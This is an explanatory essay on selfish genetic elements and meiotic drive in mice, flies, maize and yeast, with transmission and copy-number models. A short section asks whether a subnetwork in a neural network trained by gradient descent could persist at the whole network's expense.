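# Selfish genetic elements and cancer as precedents for parts that defect from the whole

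## What does it mean for a part to gain at the whole's expense?

Selfish genetic elements are stretches of DNA that raise their own transmission to the next generation while being neutral or harmful to the organism that carries them. Some house mice carry one called R2d2, a block of repeated DNA on chromosome 2. *R2d2 Drives Selfish Sweeps in the House Mouse* (Didion, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the long version of this block rose in frequency from 18% to 62% over 13 generations in a laboratory colony. It rose because many mothers with one long and one short version passed the long one to well over half of their pups. Those mothers had smaller litters, averaging 6.5 pups against 8.1 for the rest.

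Chance is a poor explanation for the rise. In 1,000 simulations of the colony without bias, the frequency after 13 generations was always between 3% and 26%. A mutation also links the effect to the repeats themselves. In one female the block had shrunk from about 34 repeats to about 11, and *R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)*, a commentary on the discovery, notes that the bias disappeared and litters became larger.

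R2d2 is a case of meiotic drive, the transmission of one gene variant to more than half of a carrier's working eggs, sperm or spores. Transposons, DNA sequences that can move or copy themselves to new places in the genome, are another large group of selfish elements. Cancer raises the same problem one level up, with cells in place of genes. In each case, a part (a gene or a cell) belongs to a whole (a genome or organism, or a body). The part defects when it increases its own representation in a way that lowers the performance or reproduction of the whole. The term "defection" comes from the study of social dilemmas, and it implies no intention when applied to genes and cells.

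### Genes, inheritance and selection

DNA is a long molecule that cells copy when they divide, and the order of its chemical units works as a set of instructions. A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects some feature of the organism, usually by specifying a protein. Genes are arranged in a row along chromosomes, and an organism's genome is all of its DNA. Most animals and plants have their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent. The two chromosomes in a pair have the same genes in the same order, but often in different versions, called alleles. The long and short forms of R2d2 behave as alleles.

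When a skin cell divides, each daughter cell receives the full double set of chromosomes. Eggs and sperm, together called gametes, are produced by meiosis, a different kind of division that halves the set. Each gamete gets only one chromosome of each pair, and it can be either one. An allele that a parent has in a single copy therefore reaches 50% of the gametes on average, which is Mendel's first law. Biologists sometimes call meiosis "fair" for this reason (Ågren and Clark, 2018, *Selfish genetic elements*). An allele that cannot change its share of the gametes can become more common, luck aside, only through its effect on how many offspring its carriers leave, so its success depends on theirs.

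The rule has exceptions, and egg production is an obvious place for them to arise. In female meiosis, one product becomes the egg, while the others become polar bodies, small cells that the body discards. *Testing a candidate meiotic drive locus identified by pool sequencing* explains that an allele that tends to end up on the egg's side therefore has a direct advantage and rises in frequency. R2d2 is an example. *A Multi-Megabase Copy Number Gain Causes Maternal Transmission Ratio Distortion*, an earlier study of R2d2, found the bias only in females with one long and one short version of the element. Males with the same pair passed on the two versions equally.

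Whether a gain lasts depends on where in the body it happens. The germline consists of the cells that can give rise to offspring, and the soma is everything else, such as skin, liver, blood and brain. A mutation that makes a liver cell divide faster may fill the liver with that cell's descendants, but they all die with the animal. A germline mutation can outlive its carrier by passing to offspring. Somatic selection is competition between cell lineages within one body during its lifetime. Werren (2011), in *Selfish genetic elements, genetic conflict, and evolutionary innovation*, lists it among the kinds of conflict inside an individual and reports the argument that development evolved to limit it by starting each body from a single cell and setting the germline apart.

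Natural selection occurs when things vary, pass their differences on to copies or offspring, and some of those differences affect how many copies or offspring they leave. The more prolific variants then become more common. Fitness is a measure of how many copies or offspring a variant leaves. The things that vary need not be organisms, although biologists applied the idea mainly to whole organisms for most of the twentieth century. Doolittle and Sapienza (1980), in *Selfish genes, the phenotype paradigm and genome evolution*, pointed out that a cell is an environment in which DNA sequences can replicate, mutate and so evolve.

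Selection can therefore run at several levels at once, and the levels can disagree. Inside a mouse with both versions of R2d2, the long one beats the short one into the egg. Among mice, mothers in which this happens have fewer pups. Werren gives the general reason for such splits: components of a genome that follow different routes into the next generation can come under selection to increase their own transmission, even to the organism's detriment. Where all the components share one route, what is good for one is good for the rest. (The Price equation, an identity from the 1970s, separates the change at one level from the change at the other.)

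### What "selfish" does and does not claim

The word "selfish" describes an effect on transmission, and biologists who use it don't credit DNA with motives. Richard Dawkins, whose book *The Selfish Gene* (1976) made the word famous, said this explicitly. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (Ågren and Patten, 2022) quotes his explanation that talk of genes "trying" to increase their numbers is shorthand for the fact that the genes still around to study are those whose effects happen to increase their numbers.

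The shorthand has still irritated people. In a follow-up in December 1980, Orgel, Crick and Sapienza admitted that "selfish" had caused difficulties, as had "junk" and other terms from the first papers on selfish DNA. The population geneticist Brian Charlesworth objected in 2006 that genes do not "want" anything and that evolution is a mechanical process of shifting frequencies. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith went further and called thinking in terms of little agents a trap, because people who start find it hard to stop.

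Ågren and Patten think a biologist may ask what a gene would do if it were trying to spread, provided she then checks the answer against a model that doesn't treat the gene as wanting anything. They use the X chromosome to show why the check matters. In Patten's own model, X-linked alleles that help males at some cost to females spread more easily than alleles that do the opposite. Intuition suggests the reverse, because females have two X chromosomes and males have one, so the X spends two thirds of its time in females. The result depended on whether a single copy in a male has the full effect of two copies in a female, which the intuitive argument ignored. The model for when an allele can gain at its carriers' expense is very short.

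### When a rare allele spreads

Take a large population of constant size in which individuals mate at random. Every offspring has two parents, so the average individual must leave two offspring for the numbers to hold steady. Now introduce an allele so rare that practically every carrier has a single copy and mates with a non-carrier. Two numbers settle what happens next:

- *k*, the fraction of a carrier's working gametes that contain the allele (0.5 if meiosis is fair);
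- *w*, the carrier's fitness, meaning its number of offspring relative to a non-carrier's.

A carrier leaves 2*w* offspring, and a fraction *k* of them inherit the allele. One copy in this generation thus becomes 2*w* × *k* copies in the next, and the allele spreads when

2*kw* > 1.

With fair meiosis, *k* is 0.5, which cancels the 2 and reduces the condition to *w* > 1, so the allele has to help its carrier. This is ordinary natural selection, and it is why the parts of an organism look as if they were built to serve the organism.

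Suppose instead that *k* is 0.95 and *w* is 0.6. Carriers lose 40% of their fitness, about what one would expect from a serious inherited disease. But 2 × 0.95 × 0.6 is 1.14, so the number of copies of the allele grows by 14% a generation. At that rate, the allele goes from one copy in 10,000 to one in 100 in about 35 generations. Under fair meiosis, the same handicap would cut its numbers by 40% every generation.

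The condition also limits how much harm the allele can do to its carrier. It can be rearranged as *w* > 1/(2*k*), and since *k* cannot exceed 1, a single-copy carrier must keep more than half of normal fitness for the allele to spread by this route, even if the allele gets into every gamete.

The same arithmetic applies to engineered genes. A CRISPR gene drive cuts the matching chromosome and is copied into the gap when the cell repairs the cut. In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) give *f*(1 + *P*) > 1 as the condition for a rare drive to spread, where *f* is the carrier's fitness and *P* is the probability that the copying succeeds. Half of a carrier's gametes would have the drive without any copying, and a share *P* of the other half acquires it, so *k* is (1 + *P*)/2. Substituting this into 2*kw*, with *w* = *f*, gives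 the left side of their condition. Published drives had values of *P* from 0.37 to 0.99. The weakest could spread even if it reduced its carriers' fitness by about a quarter, and the strongest even if it reduced it by almost half.

Whether R2d2 gains overall is less clear than the opening figures suggest. Its bias operates only in females, so the calculation must treat mothers and fathers separately. Didion and colleagues put the average share that mothers transmit at about 0.7 and the loss of fitness at about 0.2. For mothers, 2*kw* is therefore 2 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 1.12, which means they pass on more copies than they would under fair meiosis, despite their smaller litters. The researchers' counts of pups support this. Fathers transmit the allele fairly. The standard formula for drive in one sex applies the fitness loss to fathers too, which gives them 0.8 and an average over the sexes of 0.96,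 just below the threshold of 1 that the allele must exceed to spread. But the only loss measured here was in litter size, and if it applies only to mothers, the average is 1.06 and the allele spreads.

The long version did so well in the colony largely because each breeding pair contributed the same number of offspring to the next generation, whatever its litter size. This removed most of the disadvantage of small litters, so *w* was close to 1 and little selection opposed the transmission bias. *Diversity Outbred Mice at 21*, a later account of the same colony, concluded that the long version would probably have replaced all the others without some intervention. In wild mice, where small litters do count, Didion and colleagues found it at only 14% overall, with wide variation from place to place. They offer several possible reasons besides the smaller litters, including a patchy sample and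 the element's dependence on other genes that vary between populations. The colony is strong evidence that a harmful allele can sweep through a population on transmission alone, but weaker evidence that this one would do so where small litters put it at a full disadvantage.

The condition applies only while the allele is rare. Once carriers start to mate with each other, some offspring inherit two copies, and the effects of having two copies can stop the allele from spreading well before it reaches the whole population. A rare allele can also disappear by chance. When Noble and colleagues simulated releasing a few drive-carrying animals into a population of 500, the outcomes fell into two clusters, with the drive either dying out almost at once or reaching a high frequency. With ten animals released and 2*kw* at 1.35, the drive was nearly certain to reach a high frequency.

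### How the idea arose

Biologists observed such parts well before they had a concept for them. In 1928 the Russian geneticist Sergey Gershenson described a fruit fly X chromosome that reached more than its share of offspring, and he saw that the resulting surplus of daughters could drive a population extinct. Östergren (1945), in *Parasitic nature of extra fragment chromosomes*, supplied the interpretation through his study of B chromosomes, which are extra chromosomes that some members of a species carry and others do well without. He wrote that in many cases they did nothing for the plant and led "an exclusively parasitic existence", because they needed to be useful only to themselves.

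Few biologists took this up. Werren attributes the neglect partly to the examples, which looked like genetic curiosities with no general lesson. The lesson came from theory, first in George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) and then in Dawkins's book ten years later. Both treated the gene as the unit that selection ultimately acts on. Because bodies last one generation while genes are passed on as copies, Dawkins distinguished replicators (the genes) from the vehicles that carry them. Once biologists pictured evolution as competition among replicators, they could easily suppose that replicators in the same vehicle might fare differently.

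In April 1980, two papers published back to back in *Nature* addressed a long-standing puzzle. The amount of DNA in a species' genome bears little relation to how complex the species seems, and much of that DNA had no known function. Biologists usually responded by looking for a hidden benefit to the organism. Orgel and Crick (1980), in *Selfish DNA*, proposed that most of the DNA with no known function had originated in sequences that spread by making additional copies of themselves within the genome and had little or no effect on the organism's features. Doolittle and Sapienza independently reached the same conclusion, arguing that if a sequence can secure its own survival in the genome, its presence doesn't have to be explained by a benefit to the organism. A lively exchange followed in the journal, and the rival view, that such DNA persists because it regulates genes or helps populations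 adapt, still has supporters.

The selfish DNA described in 1980 was mostly harmless. The term "selfish genetic element" dates from a 1988 review by Werren and two colleagues, who defined it to include elements that are neutral for the organism as well as those that damage it. Defection is narrower, because it must harm the whole. A transposon that sits harmlessly in an idle stretch of chromosome is a selfish genetic element, but it has not defected. Opinion about how common these elements are has changed greatly since 1945. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026), in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, describe them as former oddities that biologists now find across the tree of life.

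### Neural networks and the question they raise

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers it multiplies by along the way are its weights, and a large network has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number, computed from the network's output, that measures how far the output falls short of what the trainers want. The usual method is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

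new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight.

A subnetwork is a subset of a network's weights that together carry out some computation, such as recognising that a word is a verb. Here the subnetwork is the part and the network is the whole.

An allele can defect because its share of the gametes, *k*, and its carrier's fitness, *w*, are separate quantities, so *k* can rise while *w* falls. Gradient descent has no counterpart to *k* and updates every weight according to a single quantity, the loss. Can a subnetwork still grow or persist in a way that leaves the network's loss higher than it would otherwise have been? If this can't happen under plain gradient descent, which changes to the training would allow it?

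## How do transposons spread through genomes they can harm?

A transposon becomes common by adding copies of itself at other positions in the genome, unlike R2d2, which stays at one position on chromosome 2 and spreads by reaching more than half of a mother's eggs. Barbara McClintock discovered transposons in maize in the 1940s, and biologists have since found them in almost every kind of organism. Many new copies do little, but some do serious damage. As Werren explains, a copy can land in a gene and disrupt it, and similar copies at different positions can recombine, deleting or rearranging stretches of chromosome. Cells also use resources transcribing large numbers of copies.

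### Cut-and-paste and copy-and-paste

A cut-and-paste transposon is usually 1,000 to 5,000 base pairs (units of DNA sequence) long. The middle contains a gene for an enzyme called transposase. The two ends have matching sequences that run in opposite directions, and transposase binds to them. *DNA transposon-based gene vehicles* (Skipper, Andersen and colleagues, 2013) describes how the bound transposase molecules bring the two ends together, cut the transposon out of the chromosome and insert it somewhere else. The cell's repair enzymes then fill the small gaps at the new site and mend the break at the old one.

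A move like this leaves the number of copies unchanged, but one way such an element can still become common is by jumping while the cell is copying its DNA before dividing. During that time, some stretches have been copied and others have not. A transposon in a copied stretch exists twice. If one of the two jumps into a stretch that hasn't been copied yet, the cell copies it again there, making three copies instead of two. Experiments on the maize elements *Ac* and *Ds* support this account. Their transposase binds best to freshly copied DNA, whose new strand still lacks certain chemical tags, and one of the two fresh copies is over six times as active as the other.

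Transposons can also spread through DNA repair. When a transposon cuts itself out of a chromosome, the cell can mend the break by using an intact matching chromosome as a template. If the template still contains the transposon, the repair restores it at the old site while the excised copy inserts elsewhere. *Tissue-specific DNA repair strategies underlie apparent high transposon activity* (Chang, Lowe and Kennedy, 2026) reviews the evidence for this in the roundworm *C. elegans*. In the worm's germline, the transposon Tc1 leaves about 100 times as many empty sites when the matching chromosome lacks Tc1, as expected if repair normally puts Tc1 back.

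The worm's body cells mostly join the broken ends directly, which leaves the site empty. Chang and colleagues found that this kind of repair produces more than 99.9% of the empty sites in body cells. They argue that it largely explains why Tc1 seemed about 1,000 times more active in body cells than in germ cells. High activity in body cells would be odd, because a new copy there dies with the animal and may damage it first. The P element of fruit flies fits the expected pattern better, since flies produce its working transposase only in the germline.

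Copy-and-paste elements, or retrotransposons, gain a copy with every successful move because the original stays in place. The cell transcribes the element into RNA, a short-lived working copy of a gene. *piRNA-Guided Transposon Silencing and Response to Stress in Drosophila Germline* describes how this RNA encodes two enzymes: reverse transcriptase, which converts the RNA back into DNA, and integrase, which inserts the DNA at a new position.

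### Parasites of parasites

Transposase acts on any stretch of DNA with the right ends, even one that has lost the transposase gene. A transposon can therefore lose its middle and keep moving if an intact relative in the same cell supplies the enzyme. *DNA Transposons* describes a large group of such remnants, called MITEs, which are only 80 to 500 base pairs long and are numerous in many plants and animals. Mammalian retrotransposons include long elements called LINEs, which encode their own copying machinery, and short ones called SINEs, which encode none and multiply using the LINE enzymes.

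These short elements are parasites of parasites, because they use the enzymes without making any. According to *Models of the spread of nonautonomous selfish transposable elements*, whether they can displace the intact elements depends on what harms the host. If the harm comes from recombination between copies already in place, a defective element that moves less often has no compensating advantage and can't spread. If transposition itself does the harm, a defective element may spread, because some of these elements also repress the movement of others and so reduce the harm to their carriers. Defective elements can't replace the intact ones entirely, however, because they stop moving when the last source of enzyme disappears.

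### Is replication a sufficient explanation?

The 1980 papers on selfish DNA argued that elements such as transposons can become common without helping the organism, until there is enough of their DNA to burden it. Doolittle and Sapienza called this process "non-phenotypic selection", meaning selection that does not act through the organism's traits.

Orgel and Crick estimated that selection against a single copy would be very weak. An insertion of 1,000 base pairs lengthens a genome of a billion by one millionth. If the disadvantage to the carrier is equally small, selection would need several million generations to remove the insertion, which could easily produce others in that time. The disadvantage becomes significant only when the amount of selfish DNA is comparable to the amount of useful DNA. They therefore expected a shifting balance between the spread of selfish DNA within genomes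 and selection against organisms with too much DNA, and they compared unchecked spread to a "cancer" of the genome.

Critics answered that organisms might need the extra DNA. Thomas Cavalier-Smith argued that large cells need a large nuclear surface with many pores to move enough RNA out of the nucleus. The amount of DNA, he argued, sets the size of that surface, so selection for larger cells would favour more DNA, whatever its sequence. He also pointed to invertebrates whose body cells contain much less DNA than their germ cells. In their December 1980 reply, Orgel, Crick and Sapienza accepted the logic of the pore argument but found some of its assumptions implausible. They saw no problem with the invertebrates, since a parasitic sequence has to persist only in the germline.

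They also agreed with the geneticist Robert Pritchard that their definition was too strict in requiring selfish DNA to make no specific contribution to the organism, because a small effect in either direction would not undermine the idea. They conceded, too, that too little DNA might sometimes be a disadvantage. They proposed a better test for a repeated sequence, which was to ask whether it is present mainly because it spreads efficiently within genomes or mainly because individuals with many copies reproduce more. They thought the word "selfish" was useful only in the first case. The test is hard to apply to a single stretch of DNA, but it shifted the dispute from terminology to why repeated sequences are present.

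At least 45% of the human genome derives from transposable elements, while less than 3% codes for proteins, according to *Transposable Elements, Inflammation, and Neurological Disease*. Cut-and-paste transposons make up only 3% of the genome, so retrotransposons account for nearly all the rest of the transposon-derived DNA. The first gapless human sequence, published in 2022, raised the total for repetitive DNA of every kind to 53.9%, according to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*. That total includes repeats that were never transposons, so it is an upper limit on the recognisable transposon share. Skipper and colleagues count about four million elements, most of which can no longer move.

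### Why a harmful element needs sex

Orgel and Crick thought of selfish DNA as a slight burden on its host. Hickey (1982), in *Selfish DNA: A Sexually-Transmitted Nuclear Parasite*, used a population model to show that it can spread even when the burden is heavy, as long as the host reproduces sexually.

Transposons can spread despite harming their carriers if they meet the condition from the previous section, 2*kw* > 1. Suppose a fly inherits one copy of a transposon from one parent and none from the other. Without transposition, half of its gametes contain the element, so *k* is 0.5. If the element adds a copy on a chromosome of a different pair before the gametes form, only a quarter of gametes get the empty chromosome from both pairs, and *k* rises to 0.75. Carriers then increase in number as long as their fitness is above two thirds of normal. With three copies on separate pairs, *k*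 is 0.875 and the minimum fitness falls to about 57%. As copies accumulate, nearly every gamete contains at least one, and the minimum approaches one half.

The calculation depends on carriers mating with non-carriers, which gives the element access to chromosomes that did not have it. In a clonal population, each offspring inherits its chromosomes from a single parent, so transposition can add copies within a carrier's lineage but cannot spread the element to another. If the element reduces fitness at all, that lineage shrinks relative to its competitors and the element becomes rarer. Ågren and Clark's *Selfish genetic elements* extends the point to self-fertilising plants, which are nearly clonal in this respect.

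Bacteria reproduce clonally but can pick up DNA from one another, and mobile DNA makes up 0 to 21% of their genomes. Werren notes that the share is larger in bacteria with more exposure to other lineages and that family relationships don't predict it. This fits the idea that opportunities for transfer determine how much mobile DNA bacteria carry, although bacteria with more exposure may also differ in other ways.

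Yeast allows a more direct test, because it can reproduce with or without mating. In 1996 Clifford Zeyl, Graham Bell and David Green introduced the retrotransposon Ty3 into sexual and asexual yeast populations, and biologists still cite their experiment as evidence that sex lets such elements colonise new genomes. Ty3 suited the experiment because its new copies form around the time two genomes are about to merge. *Ty3 Retrotransposon Hijacks Mating Yeast RNA Processing Bodies to Infect New Genomes* reports that when a yeast cell detects the pheromone of the opposite mating type, it raises the activity of Ty3 genes 50- to 80-fold.

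Another group later examined the genomes of yeast that had evolved for about 1,000 generations and reported that transposons declined quickly in asexual populations but held steady in sexual ones. *Asexual Experimental Evolution of Yeast Does Not Curtail Transposable Elements* re-examined this result and concluded that the decline was probably an artefact of sequencing too few reads per genome. It adds that wild yeast has transposons even though it mates extremely rarely.

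This dispute is about how many copies a population retains, whereas Hickey's result is about how a rare and harmful element starts to spread. Sex can help such an element spread without leaving the population with more copies, because it also shuffles chromosomes into new combinations, which makes it easier for selection to remove harmful insertions. The reanalysis doesn't refute Hickey's argument, but the argument doesn't predict that sexual species always have more transposons.

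### What stops the copies from accumulating

An element that has entered a population should go on multiplying until something checks it. Charlesworth and Charlesworth (1983), in *The population dynamics of transposable elements*, worked out where the number of copies settles. Their model with selection uses these quantities:

- *n*, the average number of copies per individual;
- *T*, the number of sites in the genome where the element can insert;
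- *u*, the probability per generation that a copy gives rise to another one;
- *v*, the probability per generation that a copy disappears from its site;
- *c*, the proportion of fitness that one additional copy costs.

Without selection, copies would increase by a fraction *u* − *v* each generation. Selection removes them because individuals with more copies than average leave fewer offspring. The two processes cancel when

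(1 − *n*/*T*) × *c* = *u* − *v*.

The first factor is included because individuals differ less in copy number as the available sites fill up, which makes selection less effective. When most sites are empty, this factor is close to 1, and the reduction in fitness from one more copy roughly equals the net rate of transposition.

In their main example, *u* is 0.01, *v* is 0.005 and *T* is 124, and an individual with *n* copies has a fitness of 1 − 0.001*n*^1.5. Transposition therefore adds 0.5% to the number of copies each generation. Selection removes only about 0.33% when the average is 5 copies, so the number rises, and about 0.62% when it is 20, so the number falls. The two balance at 12.56 copies, where average fitness is about 95.5% of what it would be without the element. John Brookfield had argued that selection could hold copy numbers steady only if many individuals died from the copies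 they carried. In this example, even individuals two standard deviations above the average number of copies have 91.3% of full fitness.

The result requires each additional copy to do more harm than the one before. If every copy reduced fitness by the same percentage, the harm would never grow enough to offset transposition. An element that could spread at all would then fill every site, unless its transposition slowed as copies accumulated. Recombination between copies is one plausible source of increasing harm, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of copies. Ten copies form 45 pairs, and 20 copies form 190.

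The balance is hard to test in living flies. Charlesworth and Charlesworth put typical transposition rates in *Drosophila* at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per generation, which implies that each copy reduces fitness by far too little to measure by comparing individuals. They also assumed an infinitely large population. When they simulated 250 individuals, the average settled at about 11.6 copies, whereas the finite-population version of their theory had predicted 15.4. The example shows that a modest reduction in fitness can be enough to contain a transposon, but it is a poor guide to how many copies a real population should have.

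Selection also affects where copies survive. Orgel, Crick and Sapienza pointed out that a transposon that usually inserts between genes has an advantage over one that lands at random, since it breaks fewer genes. The retrotransposons R1 and R2 insert into genes for ribosomal RNA. An animal has long rows of near-identical copies of these genes, so losing one matters little. Werren thinks this helps to explain how R1 and R2 have persisted so long without any clear benefit to their hosts.

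### The P element invasion

A balance of this kind takes time to establish. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, geneticists had a rare chance to study a transposon that had only just arrived. In the 1970s they noticed that when wild males mated with females from long-established laboratory stocks, the offspring were often sterile, with stunted ovaries or testes. The surviving germ cells had many new mutations. When wild females mated with laboratory males, the offspring were normal.

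The cause was the P element, a cut-and-paste transposon that wild flies had and most laboratory stocks lacked. The explanation that has since become standard, which Charlesworth and Charlesworth mention, is that the element had spread through wild populations only recently, after geneticists collected the ancestors of their stocks. It probably came from another species, *Drosophila willistoni*, although nobody knows what carried it across. In the harmful crosses, it transposed far more often than fly transposons usually do.

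Good, Meister and colleagues (1989), in *Rapid spread of transposable P elements in experimental populations of Drosophila melanogaster*, re-created the invasion of a fly population by P elements. They set up laboratory populations in which 1%, 5% or 10% of the genomes contained P elements and followed them for 20 generations, and the elements spread rapidly. In one of their experiments, they also crossed flies from different generations to test whether the flies could cause or suppress sterility. Both abilities were correlated with the amount of P element DNA. The results make it plausible that P elements recently swept through the wild population, and they show that resistance can appear soon after the elements do.

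That resistance depends largely on piRNAs, short RNA molecules that germ cells use to recognise transposons. The fly genome has regions that consist mostly of old transposon fragments. Germ cells transcribe these regions and cut the RNA into piRNAs. Each piRNA attaches to a protein and pairs with RNA from any matching transposon elsewhere in the genome. The protein then destroys that RNA or shuts down the element that produced it. One such region, *flamenco*, helps to control *Gypsy*, a retrotransposon that can form virus-like particles in the cells around the developing egg and infect the germ cells from there. When a P element happens to insert into one of these regions, the cell starts to make piRNAs against all P elements.

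Mothers pass piRNAs to their offspring in the egg, but sperm contribute few or none, so the direction of the cross matters. A daughter of a wild father and a laboratory mother inherits active P elements without the piRNAs that would silence them, and the elements damage her germ cells. If her mother is wild, she also inherits the piRNAs. For the same reason, crosses between populations often reveal selfish elements that had gone unnoticed within each.

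Silencing transposons can also harm the host. The fungus *Neurospora* mutates repeated sequences so thoroughly that it can hardly keep a duplicated gene, and new genes often start as duplicates. Silenced transposons can't move, and they usually accumulate mutations until no copy works, so a family of transposons lasts only if some copy reaches a new species first. Werren cites a study of *Drosophila* genomes in which about a third of transposon families had come from recent transfers between species. The study estimated an average of one transfer per family every 25 million years.

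### Transposons that hosts came to use

Some transposons now perform useful functions for their hosts. Vertebrate immune cells build their antibody genes by cutting segments out of a long row of alternatives and joining some of those that remain, so different cells make different antibodies. The enzyme that does the cutting probably descends from a transposase, and the sequences it recognises resemble the ends of a transposon. Less dramatic examples are more common. Werren reports that about a quarter of human promoters, the regions where transcription of a gene begins, contain conserved fragments of transposons. He also warns that a fragment's position near a gene doesn't prove that the fragment is useful. Deleting it may damage the gene, so even a slightly harmful insertion can survive there for a long time.

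Such cases have revived the view that transposons exist because they help organisms evolve. *The "mobile bricks" of human evolution* describes them as material for new forms of gene regulation, but also as parasites that generally do not benefit their hosts. *On causal roles and selected effects* argues more bluntly that the later recruitment of a few copies cannot explain why the genome acquired the vast majority, which were never useful to the organism. This is a strong point, because natural selection cannot preserve a sequence for a benefit that does not yet exist.

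Doolittle set out a subtler possibility in a review published with Livnat's *Interaction-based evolution*. Transposons spread because of selection within genomes, and selection among organisms works against them. But species that contain them might split into new species more often or die out less often, and so come to outnumber species without them. Livnat considered the question open, since biologists disagree about whether selection among species is strong enough for this.

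The test that Orgel, Crick and Sapienza proposed is more useful here than a permanent label. The antibody enzyme's genes no longer make extra copies of themselves and spread only when the animals that carry them reproduce, so they are not selfish now, even if their ancestor was. The retrotransposons HeT-A and TART are harder to classify because they still multiply by transposition, as other selfish transposons do, but fruit flies depend on it. Most animals have an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of their chromosomes, which otherwise get shorter with each round of copying. Fruit flies have lost this enzyme, and HeT-A and TART rebuild the ends instead by repeatedly inserting new copies of themselves there.

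## How does meiotic drive cheat fair inheritance?

A meiotic driver, unlike a transposon, gains its extra share of a carrier's offspring at the expense of the version on the matching chromosome. In males and fungi, drivers usually do this by disabling the sperm or spores that lack them. In females, they affect which chromosome enters the egg.

### Killing rival sperm and spores

The *t* haplotype of house mice is a block of genes that covers about a third of chromosome 17 and passes from parent to offspring as a unit. A male with one *t* chromosome and one normal chromosome makes equal numbers of sperm with each, but 90 to 100% of his pups inherit *t*, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026). Females with the same pair of chromosomes pass *t* to about half their pups.

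Several genes in the block act early, while bridges still connect the developing sperm cells. Their products disturb the enzyme SMOK, which controls tail beating, in both *t* sperm and normal sperm. Later, the *t* sperm produce an altered form of SMOK that stays in the cell that made it and partly restores normal swimming. Normal sperm lack this form, so they swim poorly.

*Segregation Distorter*, in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, consists of a killer gene and a separate target. *Meiotic drive mechanisms* (Courret, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes the killer as a shortened duplicate of a gene that helps control traffic into and out of the cell nucleus. The shortened protein lacks the signal for leaving the nucleus and ends up in the wrong place. The target, *Responder*, is an array of repeated DNA. Sperm cells whose chromosome has a long array fail to pack their DNA properly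 and do not mature. How the misplaced protein causes this is still unclear.

In a meiotic drive system with a killer gene and a separate target, the killer can end up on the same chromosome as a sensitive target. Geneticists call this a "suicide" chromosome because it destroys itself. The killer gene can spread only if it is usually inherited with a resistant target.

The *wtf* genes of fission yeast avoid this problem because a single gene encodes both a poison and its antidote. When a yeast cell with one copy of such a gene forms four spores, the poison gets into all of them. Only the two spores that inherit the gene have the antidote, which moves the poison into a storage compartment where it does no harm, so the other two die.

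Disabling rival sperm doesn't by itself pass a driver to more offspring. Suppose a driver raises its share of a male's working sperm to *k* purely by disabling sperm that don't carry it. He then has only 1/(2*k*) of the normal number of working sperm. If his fertility relative to normal, *w*, fell in the same proportion, 2*kw* would equal 1 and the driver would gain nothing. The *t* haplotype gains because males make far more sperm than they need, so the surviving sperm can fertilise the eggs that the disabled ones would have reached.

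### Getting into the egg

Female meiosis discards most of its products, so a driver can gain an advantage there without destroying anything that would have become an offspring. In maize, mothers with one copy of an abnormal form of chromosome 10, called Ab10, pass it to about 70 to 83% of their offspring. Ab10 has large blocks of repeated DNA, called knobs, and genes for motor proteins that move along the fibres that pull chromosomes apart.

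Ab10 depends on recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes early in meiosis. After an exchange with its normal partner, a chromosome can have one strand with a knob and one without. When the strands separate in the second division, the motor proteins pull the knobbed strand ahead towards the end of the row of four cells, and the egg develops from a cell at one end. Plants with two copies of Ab10 produce fewer seeds and less viable pollen. Only about 6% of maize lines have Ab10.

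The centromere, the region of every ordinary chromosome where the fibres attach, could drive in a similar way. In mice, driving centromeres are larger, bind more of the attachment proteins and tend to face the egg's side of the cell. *Meiotic Drive in House Mice* (Arora and Dumont, 2022) describes hybrids between a strain with a moderate amount of centromere DNA and another with little. Chromosomes from the first strain entered the eggs more often.

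Centromere drive would also explain why centromere DNA and the proteins that bind to it are among the fastest-evolving parts of the genome, even though centromeres do the same job in every species. If larger or stickier centromeres repeatedly gain an advantage, and changes in the proteins repeatedly remove it, both the DNA and the proteins should change rapidly. Some researchers suspect that R2d2 works as an additional centromere, but Arora and Dumont note that no specific evidence supports this yet.

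### How common should the *t* haplotype be?

How far a driver spreads depends on what happens to individuals with two copies. Most *t* haplotypes contain mutations that kill embryos with two copies. In 1957 the geneticist Bruck modelled the balance between these deaths and drive in males, assuming a very large population in which mice mate at random. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element in a Wild House Mouse Population* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) uses his model as its baseline.

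Let *q* be the frequency of *t* among adults' chromosomes. No adult has two copies, so a fraction 2*q* of adults have one. Half of carrier mothers' eggs contain *t*, so its frequency among all eggs is *q*. A fraction *k* of carrier fathers' working sperm contain it, so its frequency among all working sperm is 2*kq*.

An embryo therefore inherits two copies, and dies, with probability 2*kq*². It inherits exactly one with probability *q*(1 − 2*kq*) + 2*kq*(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2*kq* − 4*kq*². Only half the chromosomes of these single-copy survivors are *t*, so the frequency among the next generation of adults is

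*q*′ = (*q* + 2*kq* − 4*kq*²) / (2(1 − 2*kq*²)).

At equilibrium, *q*′ equals *q*. Dividing both sides by *q* and rearranging gives 4*kq*² − 4*kq* + 2*k* − 1 = 0. One solution exceeds 1/2, which is impossible if no adult has two copies. The other is

*q* = 1/2 − √(*k*(1 − *k*)) / (2*k*).

At *k* = 0.9, the square root is 0.3, the second term is one sixth, and *q* is one third, so two thirds of adults are carriers and one embryo in five dies. At *k* = 0.8, *q* is a quarter and half of adults are carriers. If drive were total (*k* = 1), every surviving mouse would be a carrier. The population should also approach equilibrium quickly, because at *k* = 0.9 a rare *t* haplotype increases by 40% a generation.

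Wild mice don't fit this prediction. *Fitness effects of a selfish gene* (Carroll, Meagher and colleagues, 2004) cites a survey of 3,263 mice from 63 populations in which only 6.2% were carriers, and a Danish survey of 1,068 in which 12% were. *Behavioral reduction in the transmission of deleterious t-haplotypes by wild house mice* (Lenington, 1991) gives a higher figure of about 25%, still far below two thirds.

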